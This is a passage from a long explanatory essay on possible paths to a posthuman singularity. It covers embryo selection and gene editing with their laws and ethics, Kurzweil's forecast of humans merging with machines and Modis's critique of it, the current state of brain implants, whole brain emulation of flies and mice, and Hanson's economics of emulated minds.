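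Disease is a small market for embryo editing, because most couples at risk can test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would pass on the disorder to every embryo. In a 2025 talk in Berkeley, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement" (germline changes are those that descendants inherit). He added that nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby. Companies that need more than a few customers will eventually have a strong incentive to offer enhancement.

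The law currently stands in the way in all the main jurisdictions:

- **United States.** Since late 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Congress has to renew the ban each year, and some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration's dislike of regulation might lead to a change. No federal law stops a company from scoring embryos for intelligence.
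- **United Kingdom.** Clinics may not implant an edited embryo, may not use eggs or sperm grown in a laboratory, and may test embryos only for serious conditions on an approved list. Some British couples have gotten around the last rule by asking for their embryos' raw data and sending it to an American company.
- **European Union.** EU rules forbid clinical trials of gene therapies that alter the germline. A separate treaty, the Oviedo Convention, binds many European countries not to alter the genes of descendants. Rules on embryo testing vary by country.
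- **China.** The biophysicist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, twin girls, in 2018, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Implanting an edited embryo became a specific crime in 2021.

Patents are another obstacle. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and the newer prime editing, told Undark that its written licenses prohibit germline use. A company could still go to a country with weaker rules, but it would struggle to sell a procedure that its own scientists could not show to be safe.

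### Side effects, ancestry and extrapolation

Some of the genetic variants linked to intelligence have also been linked to autism or anorexia, so critics worry that selecting for intelligence would make these conditions more common. For a gain of a few IQ points, the evidence is fairly reassuring. In a study of American children, those with higher values of the 16 percent score had slightly fewer symptoms of attention disorder and psychosis and no more autistic traits. But the study compared children from different families, so better-off homes could explain part of the difference. Among siblings, a higher score was associated with somewhat better health but had no significant link with general happiness. Pearce expected embryo selection to raise happiness along with intelligence, but parents who wanted both would apparently have to select for both, and would get less of each than if they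 selected for it alone.

Ancestry is a more certain problem. Most of the people in genetic studies have European ancestors, and Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* warns that there is little guarantee the predictions work for others. In the same American study, the 16 percent score kept 66 percent of its strength among African Americans and 59 percent among East Asian Americans, though the second figure comes from only 136 children. In those two groups, the best of ten embryos would gain 4 to 5 points instead of 7. Larger and more varied studies could close most of this gap.

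Predictions for people unlike anyone alive are much less reliable. Researchers fit scores to the existing population and assume that the effects of variants add up. In the simplified example with 10,000 variants, an average person has 10,000 unfavorable copies, so replacing all of them would add more than 1,300 points. Nobody knows what an IQ of 1,400 would mean, and the total reflects the assumption that effects add up more than it reflects human potential. Even the 130 points at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's table would take an average embryo to an IQ of 230, far above anyone researchers could have studied to learn how the variants combine.

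Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, cites animal breeding as evidence that such extrapolation can work. Breeders have pushed animals far past their original range. At eight weeks, meat chickens of a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much as chickens of a 1957 breed. But the newer birds also suffer from leg and heart problems that come with fast growth. Breeders could also see how each generation turned out before breeding the next, while iterated embryo selection would combine ten generations of changes in one child without those checks.

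### The wait for a researcher

A child selected as an embryo in 2026 is unlikely to do independent research before the early 2050s. IVF also accounts for a small share of births, about 96,000 or 2.6 percent of American births in 2023, according to Undark. If every one of those children gained 5 IQ points, the average IQ of that year's births would rise by 0.13 points.

The effect on the number of exceptionally able people would be larger, because a small rise in an average greatly increases the number of people far above it. Among 96,000 children with an average IQ of 100, about 130 would score above 145, compared with about 370 if the average rose by 5 points. A few hundred extra people of that ability each year would be valuable to any country, and universal use of the practice might noticeably speed up science. Some writers hope that enhanced humans could help make superintelligent machines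 safe, but people selected as embryos today will be too young to contribute to AI research that finishes in the next twenty years.

The known technologies therefore support a weak version of the posthuman hypothesis, in which each generation is a little more intelligent than it would otherwise be. The strong version depends on laboratory-grown eggs and sperm or on editing dozens of genes at once. It also depends on predictions that no one has been able to test.

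### Ethical objections

Ball (2026) calls Nucleus's service eugenics in *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*. Sadeghi rejects the word and says that Nucleus only gives people information. Defenders usually add that twentieth-century eugenics was wrong because governments sterilized people by force, whereas these parents choose freely. That difference is real, but it doesn't answer critics who object to ranking future people by their genes, whoever does the ranking. The choice also may not stay entirely free if schools and neighbors come to expect a good score.

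The Catholic Church objects to embryo selection because parents discard embryos. IVF usually creates more embryos than a couple will use, so scoring affects which ones they keep more than how many they discard. This only partly answers the objection, because the gain in intelligence rises with the number of embryos, which gives couples a reason to create extra ones. Iterated selection would also use up whole batches of embryos for every child.

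Selection and editing also raise different questions about harm. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, quoted in Undark, said in 2018 that an embryo before implantation "is not an actual person but a possible person". A child chosen for a high score has little reason to complain, because the alternative was a different child, but a child whose embryo was damaged by an edit has a much stronger complaint, as do that child's descendants. The case for caution is therefore stronger for editing than for selection, even if both aim at the same trait.

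D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't afford. The advantage is currently smaller than the one many of these families get from good schools, but it could grow if the technology improves and rich families use it for several generations. Supporters reply that prices fall and that everyone benefits from the discoveries of clever people. Public funding would answer the fairness objection more directly, but it would also involve the government again in decisions about which children people have.

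Public disapproval may not hold the practice back. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, describes a survey in which 61 percent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When asked in general terms, people preferred screening for disease. But when 1,467 Americans had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

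## Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines

Embryo selection can raise IQ by a few points, but only in people not yet born. Ray Kurzweil expects living adults to gain far more by joining their brains to computers. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2045 people will multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the AI they have created. He calls this event the Singularity.

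Writers disagree about which hypothesis Kurzweil's merger belongs to. Eden and colleagues, in an overview Pearce co-wrote, cite Kurzweil for the posthuman hypothesis. But in his own chapter of the same book, Pearce groups Kurzweil with Yudkowsky among those who expect self-improving AI to make human programmers redundant. In his 2005 talk, Vinge instead sorted forecasts by speed and listed Kurzweil's book as a soft takeoff.

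In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) makes claims that fit both hypotheses. Consistent with the machine hypothesis, he expects information technology to match every human skill within several decades, including emotional and moral intelligence. He also writes that after the singularity there will be no distinction between human and machine, and that the resulting world will still be human. In his timeline, human-level AI arrives first, in 2029, and people merge with it over the next sixteen years. Machines would therefore cause the singularity, and posthumans would live after it. If the merger failed or came late, his forecast would become a machine singularity that left people out.

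### The argument from acceleration

Kurzweil reaches his dates by extending trends. Eden and colleagues set out the reasoning in four steps:

1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. There are good reasons to expect the acceleration to continue for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, technology will radically transform human bodies, minds, societies and economies.
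4. So this transformation is likely.

For the second step, Kurzweil relies on the argument of his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that evolution uses what one stage has produced to build the next. DNA produced brains, brains produced technology, and each generation of tools helps people make a better one. He concludes that progress grows exponentially, and that in computing even the rate of exponential growth rises. His law is a generalization from past trends, so it is only as good as the evidence that they will continue.

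Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. A century contains ten doublings, so the twenty-first century would see about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, or 20,000 years' worth at the rate of the year 2000.

The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L* that this reasoning quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil wrote that, starting in 2000, twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the next twenty years' worth only seven. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubled every ten years, the first four intervals would be about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and progress would always stay finite. Kurzweil himself says that growth would remain finite but would look like a rupture to people who had not enhanced themselves.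 A more serious difficulty is that nobody has a unit for measuring "twenty years of progress".

### How the merger would work

Kurzweil's argument starts with the slowness of the human brain. Its hundred trillion connections work in parallel, which makes it good at recognizing patterns, but its basic operations are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. Evolution can't fix this soon, since the brains of even the most advanced mammals grew by only about a cubic inch every hundred thousand years.

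Kurzweil's plan begins with implants like those that already restore lost functions. Later, robots he calls nanobots, small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, would exchange signals with neurons without surgery. They would first supply virtual reality from inside the nervous system and then add capacity for thought.

After that, he expects the artificial part of each mind to double in power every year while the biological part stays about the same. If the artificial part started with a millionth of the biological part's power, it would catch up in 20 years and be a million times more powerful after another 20. Nearly all of the person's thinking would then happen on non-biological hardware. This is close to uploading, except that the change would be gradual and wouldn't require scanning and copying the brain.

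The calculation treats the two parts as one mind, no matter how little information passes between them. But if the connection is slow, a person with a huge artificial part is hard to distinguish from a person who owns a powerful computer. The merger therefore depends at least as much on how fast the two parts can communicate as on computing power.

### Modis's S-curves and Kurzweil's reply

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis attacked the second step of the argument in "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", a chapter of the collection edited by Eden and colleagues. He argues that natural growth never stays exponential. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly and then run short of grass. Their growth at any moment depends both on how many rabbits there are and on how much room remains:

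dX/dt = a·X·(1 − X/M)

X is the number of rabbits, M is the most the field can support, and a sets the speed of growth. While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. Growth slows as X approaches M, so the curve is shaped like a stretched S. When the population reaches half its maximum, the exponential curve it seemed to be following is already twice as high.

Modis concludes that the trends Kurzweil relies on have at most about a fourteenfold rise left. He gets this limit by assuming that nothing can seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its final size. The limit doesn't follow from the equation, because a curve at a thousandth of its ceiling looks at least as exponential as one at a tenth.

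His own forecasts show how risky this is. When Intel's largest processor had about 3 billion transistors, he expected the number on a processor to rise less than eightfold before leveling off. By 2022 the best chips had 114 billion. He also thought Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but it is now above 90 percent.

Kurzweil's reply follows the chapter in the same book. He points out that he had already discussed S-curves, in five sections. In his view, each technology follows an S-curve, and another technology takes over when it nears its limit. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then moved to transistors and later to integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to come next. He measures progress in calculations per second per dollar, which he says had grown exponentially through all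 these changes for over a century. He thinks physics allows a further improvement of trillions of times. Car accidents, AIDS cases and nuclear power, which fill much of Modis's chapter, are not information technologies, so Kurzweil considers their S-curves irrelevant.

Kurzweil is right about those examples, but Modis made a stronger argument. A series of S-curves can itself lie on a larger S-curve, with the steps getting smaller near the top. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, though it bears directly on whether the series will continue. A successor has arrived four times in the past, but that doesn't guarantee that the next one will arrive on schedule. Kurzweil said in 2005 that computing capacity was doubling roughly every year, and in 2012 that the trend was speeding up, but the performance of AI chips has recently been doubling about every 2.3 years.

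### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a set of charts titled "Countdown to Singularity". They plot major events in biological and technological history by how long ago each one happened and how long it was until the next. He dates complex cells to two billion years after the origin of life and the World Wide Web to fourteen years after the personal computer. The points fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

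Anyone can get a pattern by choosing the right events, so Kurzweil also combined fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same line. The lists are less independent than they look, because two are by Modis, who collected much of the data. Modis admits that one of the timelines he used came without dates, so he added them himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses.

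Even independent lists would share a bias, because people remember recent events in more detail. Modis merged his timelines into 28 milestones, which he dated by counting back from 2000. On average, each happened about 2.2 times as long ago as the next. He put the Internet and the human genome 5 years before 2000, the transistor and the structure of DNA 50, modern physics 100, the Industrial Revolution 223 and the Renaissance 539. Any list spaced like this produces a straight line on Kurzweil's charts that leads to the date when somebody made the list. A scholar in 1500 who remembered the past in the same way would have found history accelerating toward 1500. Modis raises this possibility himself, recalling that when a woman told him Facebook belonged on the list, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed.

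Modis also fitted curves to the milestones. The exponential curve predicted events on the scale of the transistor or the Internet in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022, but nothing like that happened. His preferred S-curve put the next milestone in 2033, but many people would say it has already arrived in the form of capable AI.

### From cheaper computing to greater intelligence

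Kurzweil based his 2045 date on the projected price of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated the capacity of a human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and rounded the population to 10¹⁰, which gives 10²⁶ for all human brains. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. At that price, a trillion dollars spent in one year would add a billion times the capacity of the whole human race.

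Hardware is now far behind that projection. In 2025, $1,000 bought roughly 10¹⁴ calculations per second on a good graphics card. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would take 40 doublings in 20 years, or one every six months. If chips keep improving by about 35 percent a year and prices stay the same, $1,000 will buy about 4 × 10¹⁶ in 2045, enough for four human brains by his estimate. A trillion dollars' worth would then match less than half of humanity. The current trend no longer supports the date, though a new kind of hardware could speed up progress.

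Better software could make up some of the difference. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil denied that he measured intelligence by speed alone and cited a planning problem studied by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. But solving the same problem 43 million times faster does not make a program 43 million times more intelligent. The figure "a billion fold" likewise describes the hardware. Recent AI models have gained ability in roughly equal steps for each tenfold increase in computing, so a billionfold increase might bring nine such steps, though those could still be enormous.

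Kurzweil's other date, 2029, has held up much better. It seemed outlandish to many people in 2005, but AI systems now complete programming tasks that take skilled people more than a day. He had expected scientists to work out the brain's methods and copy them into software. AI companies took a somewhat different approach and mostly trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data.

His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), gives neural networks much more of the credit and keeps both dates. It describes the merger more specifically, as a connection in the 2030s between the outer layers of the brain and artificial neurons in the cloud. It also predicts a smaller gain, "millions of times" the computing power of people's biology rather than a billion.

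### Brain implants in 2026

The best-known company working on such a connection is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralyzed from the neck down in a swimming accident. On January 28, 2024, a surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. Before the surgery, Arbaugh used a stick in his mouth to work a tablet. The implant lets him move a cursor by intending to move it, so he can browse the web and play chess.

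Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", which overstates what the device does. It reads signals from the motor cortex and turns them into cursor movements, and any chatbot he uses is still on the screen.

In January 2026, Neuralink reported 21 participants in its trials. Its device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. Its rival Synchron had implanted ten people by 2025 with a device that has only 16 electrodes but reaches the brain through a blood vessel, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. University researchers have produced the best published results on speech, each with a single patient who could no longer speak clearly or at all. The last column of the table gives their speeds in bits, at a generous ten bits per word and with no correction for errors.

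| Study | Electrodes | Result | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, first patient, 2024 | 1,024 | Cursor control | 8 |
| Stanford, 2023 | 128 | 62 words a minute, 24% wrong | about 10 |
| UC San Francisco, 2023 | 253 | 78 words a minute, 25% wrong | about 13 |
| UC Davis, 2024 | 256 | 32 words a minute, 2.5% wrong | about 5 |

These systems transmit at most about a tenth of the 100 bits per second that Vinge had in mind for stroke victims in 1993. He overestimated the speed needed to be useful, since 8 bits per second has already changed Arbaugh's life. His estimate of 1 million bits per second through the optic nerve is about 125,000 times Arbaugh's rate.

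Adding electrodes doesn't automatically close the gap. Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes pick up around 200 million bits of raw voltage readings per second, but almost none of that data is part of a message the patient wants to send. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, about 85 percent of his electrode threads had slipped out of place. He set his record of 8 bits per second afterward, because engineers had improved the software that interprets the remaining signals.

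Newer trials extend the same approach to other machines. In July 2026 Neuralink showed a participant steering an electric wheelchair by thought, and the company is also testing a robotic arm. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese report on the company, says the wheelchair demonstrates what is technically possible, but that Neuralink still has to prove safety, stability and effectiveness. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the implant did this in another trial, using the patient's own voice from before the illness, but that peer-reviewed data are still to come.

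All of these devices carry information out of the brain, but the merger also requires sending information in. The most successful device for this is still the cochlear implant, which has given hearing to more than a million people, each with at most about two dozen electrodes per implant. In a trial published in 2025, a retinal implant improved the sight of 26 of the 32 people who completed a year. It has 378 light-sensitive pixels, while the optic nerve has about a million fibers. Neuralink's device for blind people stimulates the visual cortex. The company has tried it in animals, including a blind pet cat, and lists a trial in people as upcoming.

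### What implants have done for healthy people

There is no good evidence that a brain implant has made a healthy person more intelligent. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with paralysis, severe speech problems or serious loss of vision, but none of enhancement. The closest result comes from research on memory. In 2018 a team at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California recorded activity in the hippocampus, which helps form memories, while epilepsy patients did a memory task. When the researchers played each patient's own successful patterns back through the electrodes, performance improved by about 35 percent. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may only have restored some of what the patients had lost. The test also measured recall of pictures over short periods, which is much narrower than general intelligence.

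A healthy user also has much less to gain from the present kind of implant. Neuralink's engineers score about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse on Arbaugh's cursor test. Caltech researchers Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behavior runs at about that rate, whether people are typing or playing Tetris, although their senses take in far more information. If the limit is how fast people can decide what to do, reading their intentions from the motor cortex will not raise it much.

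Kurzweil could answer that his nanobots would bypass this limit, because they would add capacity to thought itself instead of waiting for a finished decision. Brain regions exchange far more than 10 bits per second. But no one has built such a nanobot, and no one knows how to write an idea into the cortex in a form the rest of the brain can use. Vinge expected this to be the hard part and wrote that simply inserting a grid of receivers "certainly won't do it".

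He suggested having the grid in place while the brain was forming, starting with animal embryos. A growing brain might learn to use the extra channel as it learns to use its eyes. If this were the only way, no one already born could merge with machines, and each hardware upgrade would require a new child to grow up with it.

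## Whole brain emulation and a society of copied minds

Whole brain emulation would copy a brain into software, avoiding the hardest part of Kurzweil's merger, which is writing thoughts into a living brain. The copy would have a human's memories and personality but could be run and duplicated like any other program, so it belongs partly to each singularity hypothesis.

*Whole Brain Emulation*, by the philosophers Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), turned the idea into a research plan after a workshop in Oxford. It distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which reproduces what a system does without necessarily reproducing the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood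 memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. By this standard, a chatbot that imitates a dead relative is a simulation, even if the family can't tell the difference.

### From a brain to a running program

In outline, the plan has four steps:

1. Scan the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice finely enough to see where neurons connect.
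2. Reconstruct the wiring. Software lines up the images, traces every neuron through them and records which cells connect to which.
3. Build a model. Researchers estimate how strong each connection is and how each neuron responds to its inputs, and write this as equations.
4. Run the model on a computer, with a simulated body and surroundings to supply its senses.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that copying a brain would not require understanding how it thinks. A technician could copy an old computer one chip at a time, knowing how each chip responds to its inputs but not what the programs are for. Similarly, researchers would need to know how neurons affect one another, but a correct copy would be intelligent even if nobody could explain why.

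To emulate a brain, researchers would need to know which details to copy. Emulation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some scale the smaller details stop mattering individually. Computers have this property because their logic doesn't depend on the path of each electron, while turbulent fluids lack it because tiny eddies can change the whole flow. If brains also lacked it all the way down to single molecules, emulation would be infeasible.

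Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a brain might be emulated, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected one of three middle levels to be enough. The choice of level greatly affects the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second |
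|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When neurons fire and how strongly they connect | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Also the currents and voltages within each neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals within each neuron | 10²⁵ |

LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in 2026, performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. In theory, that is enough for the first level, but the second would take about 4,500 such machines. Two of the workshop's participants thought early emulations might need more detail than any of these levels include, down to the arrangement of protein complexes.

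### Koene, Bray and the missing chemistry

The neuroscientist Randal Koene argued for pursuing emulation in his chapter of the 2012 collection edited by Eden and colleagues. He called the goal "substrate-independent minds", by analogy with programs that can run on many kinds of computer. A mind that could move to new hardware could adapt to conditions that would kill a human body. Koene also thought emulation offered a better defense against superintelligent machines than trying to make them friendly, which he said nobody knew how to do. He argued that people already live among others of roughly equal intelligence without any individual dominating, and that a similar balance might hold if humans could upgrade themselves as fast as machines improved.

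The analogy is shaky because the present balance depends on limits that emulation would remove. Emulated people with more money for hardware could make a thousand copies of themselves and think a thousand times faster than a rival, which no one can do today.

In the next chapter, the biologist Dennis Bray, who had spent much of his career studying how bacteria process information, objected that copying neurons and their connections would leave out essential chemistry. A bacterium has no neurons, but it can find food by comparing what it senses now with what it sensed a few seconds ago, a memory it stores as chemical tags on its proteins. A neuron contains far more machinery of this kind, which a wiring diagram doesn't record.

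Koene, who wrote the response to Bray's chapter, treats the amount of detail an emulation needs as an engineering question. Researchers would divide the brain into pieces small enough to test, record each piece's inputs and outputs, and add chemistry to the model until it predicts the outputs correctly. They could leave out any molecule that didn't affect the results. This is a good answer to the claim that chemistry makes emulation impossible, since researchers can measure chemicals as well as wiring. But it leaves open the possibility that a wiring diagram lacks much of what is needed to reproduce a mind.

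Recent work supports Bray about the chemistry and gives Koene some reason for hope. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, point out that two connections can look alike under an electron microscope but behave differently. Recording the brain's activity doesn't fully solve the problem, because many settings of a model can produce the same activity. They propose recording how small pieces of tissue respond to drugs and other interventions, then imaging the same pieces with their molecules labeled. A machine learning system would learn to predict the behavior from the images, and researchers could then apply it to brains whose activity nobody had recorded.

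The data to train such a system don't yet exist. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where the inputs and outputs are unusually clear, and accept that the research program fails if the method doesn't work there.

### What fly and worm models reproduce

Neuroscientists have had a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, and models based on its connectome reproduce some of its behavior, but no one has produced a faithful emulation in the forty years since. That is probably the best evidence that emulating a brain takes more than its wiring diagram.

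Fruit flies are now the main test of whole brain emulation. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain, from a female, has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026, an international team published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes how the team cut the tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year. Because the map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, researchers can now trace signals from the eyes to the legs.

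Even a crude model built on the female map works better than many neuroscientists expected. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron the same properties. They set the strength of each connection to its synapse count times a single constant, positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits. When they switched on the model's touch-sensitive neurons, activity spread to the small group of cells that makes a real fly groom its antennae. The model also made correct predictions about feeding.

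This is encouraging evidence for scale separation, at least for simple reflexes, but it may not carry over to mammals. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that fly brains are wired in much the same way from one fly to the next, and that this wiring drives their behavior. In the mammalian cortex, much more depends on learning.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a similar model to a simulated fly body, which walked and groomed itself. Some people called it an upload. The model's map stops at the neck, so other software had to turn the brain's signals into steps. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the model also can't form memories, because its connections don't change with experience. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation retained what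 the animal had learned, a test that no fly model has passed.

Realistic movement is weak evidence that a model works like the animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used a model of a worm's brain to control a simulated fly's body. They fed signals from 148 sensors on the fly into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, but the trained network had done all the learning, and a randomly connected brain would have worked equally well. After the male fly's map came out, enthusiasts made virtual flies play video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could check had a similar flaw.

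Predictions about living animals are a better test. Researchers who simulated the nerve cord found neurons that should make a fly's legs move rhythmically, then confirmed this by activating the neurons with light in real flies. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a simulation of part of the fly's visual system that correctly predicts which neurons respond to which images. But its makers had to fill in missing settings by training the model on a visual task, and a different task might require different settings.

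### Mice, humans and the price of a neuron

The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the whole. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimeters. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of a brain. By 2025, researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

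Correcting software's tracing errors by hand has been the main expense in mapping brains. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a whole mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging it would cost $200 million to $300 million, and the corrections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, corrections for the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

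Those figures are already out of date on the cost of checking. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better AI has cut it to about the cost of imaging, at least for samples of a cubic millimeter. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total might be around half a billion dollars. The images would still fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and images of a human brain would fill at least 2,000 times as much before compression.

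The recording of neural activity is improving more slowly than brain mapping and faces harder physical limits. Nobody has recorded every spike from even 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's nervous system and 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain, mostly too slowly to catch individual spikes. In mammals, researchers will have to infer much of what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, so the method Kording and colleagues propose is very important.

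Running the model is the easier part for now. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single advanced AI chip could do the calculations for a simple model of a mouse brain, although it has too little memory to hold one.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* website calls faithful emulation of brains with under a million neurons increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Both dates are little more than informed guesses, because nobody has shown which details a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding, or AI systems that could do the research, might greatly change the schedule.

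### Hanson's economy of copies

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen if emulation worked before anyone built human-level AI. He predicted a sharp transition in which uploads multiply quickly, wages fall and total wealth rises. He developed the forecast in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated person.

Wages fall because of copying. Training a human programmer takes more than twenty years, but copying an emulated one takes as long as copying a file. Suppose running a copy costs $2 an hour and employers pay $60. Anyone who owns suitable hardware can make $58 an hour by running another copy, and people will keep doing so until pay falls close to $2. Emulations could live on that, since it covers their hardware, but humans couldn't. Hanson expects humans to stop working and live on their investments, which would grow very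 fast. Those with no investments would depend on charity or the state.

He thinks employers would copy only the best workers, so most of a population that could reach trillions would be copies of fewer than a thousand people.

Copying would also remove a brake on growth. Today, if a country builds more factories without more workers, each new factory adds less than the last. In Hanson's economy, factories make computers and computers run workers, so labor and equipment can grow together. The economy could then double about as fast as factories could produce their own replacements. Hanson compares this with earlier jumps in growth:

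| Way of life | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 67 times |
| Emulations | about a month | 180 times |

At that rate the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in one year, as much as it would in 180 years at the industrial pace. For humans watching from outside, that would be a break in history, even if no emulation were cleverer than the person it was copied from.

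Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so a calendar month would feel like 83 years to the emulation. To emulations, their economy would seem to grow more slowly than today's does to us. He guesses that their era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, but they would experience that as a millennium or more.

Whether this counts as a singularity under Eden's stricter definition depends on whether speed alone can make a mind superintelligent. Hanson's emulations have what Vinge called weak superhumanity. A thousand emulated scientists running at a thousand times human speed could do a million years of thinking in a year, but their experiments would still take as long as anyone else's.

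The monthly doubling time is the least secure part of the forecast. Two earlier jumps are too few to establish a pattern, and the estimates for foragers are based on little evidence. For the economy to double in a month, mines, power stations and chip factories would have to double as well, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Emulated engineers could finish the plans in an afternoon, but the concrete would take just as long to set. A doubling time of a year or two is easier to believe, though still far outside historical experience. The predicted fall in wages is more secure because it depends only on cheap copying and competition. Governments could prevent it only by limiting the number of copies.

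Most of this argument applies equally to AI workers that were never human, since they can also run fast and in many copies. Hanson's economics is therefore relevant even if nobody ever uploads a brain.

### Would the upload be conscious, and would it be the same person?

Hanson's economy needs emulations that can do a person's job. Sandberg and Bostrom list two further standards of success: that the emulation has the same kind of conscious experiences as the original brain, and that it is a continuation of the same person. They set both aside as too difficult to test.

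Functionalists think a sufficiently exact emulation would be conscious. Others hold that consciousness depends on biology or, like Pearce, that no digital computer can be conscious. An emulation's claim to be conscious would carry more weight than a chatbot's, because the emulation would talk about feelings for the same internal reasons as the person it came from. A skeptic could still reply that the copy reproduces everything that makes people say they are conscious without being conscious itself.

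A conscious copy of a person might still be a different person from the original. Suppose a scanner could copy a woman's brain without harming her. She would go home, and the copy would wake up in a computer with all her memories. The two would soon have different experiences, and if someone then shot her, the copy's survival would be little comfort to her. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so only the copy would remain, but it's hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into her.

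Chalmers, who discussed uploading in his 2010 paper on the singularity, found this argument strong but also gave one on the other side. Suppose surgeons replaced a man's neurons with chips, as the functionalists described, changing 1 percent of his brain each month. It seems unlikely that he would die in any particular month, and after 100 months his brain would be entirely artificial. If he survives that, the speed of the replacement may not matter, and he might survive a quick upload too. Chalmers thought gradual replacement was the safest way to upload.

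The philosopher Derek Parfit would have rejected the question in this form. He argued that people have reason to care about the continuation of their memories, character and plans, rather than identity itself. This continuation comes in degrees and can hold for two successors at once. On his view, the woman could reasonably regard the copy as about as good as ordinary survival, even though it wouldn't strictly be her.

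Hanson's emulations would face the problem every working day. He expects them to make copies of themselves for single tasks, and each copy would work for a few hours and then end. He thinks emulations would come to see a copy's ending as something like forgetting an afternoon. A person today would more likely call it death, at least if they were the copy.

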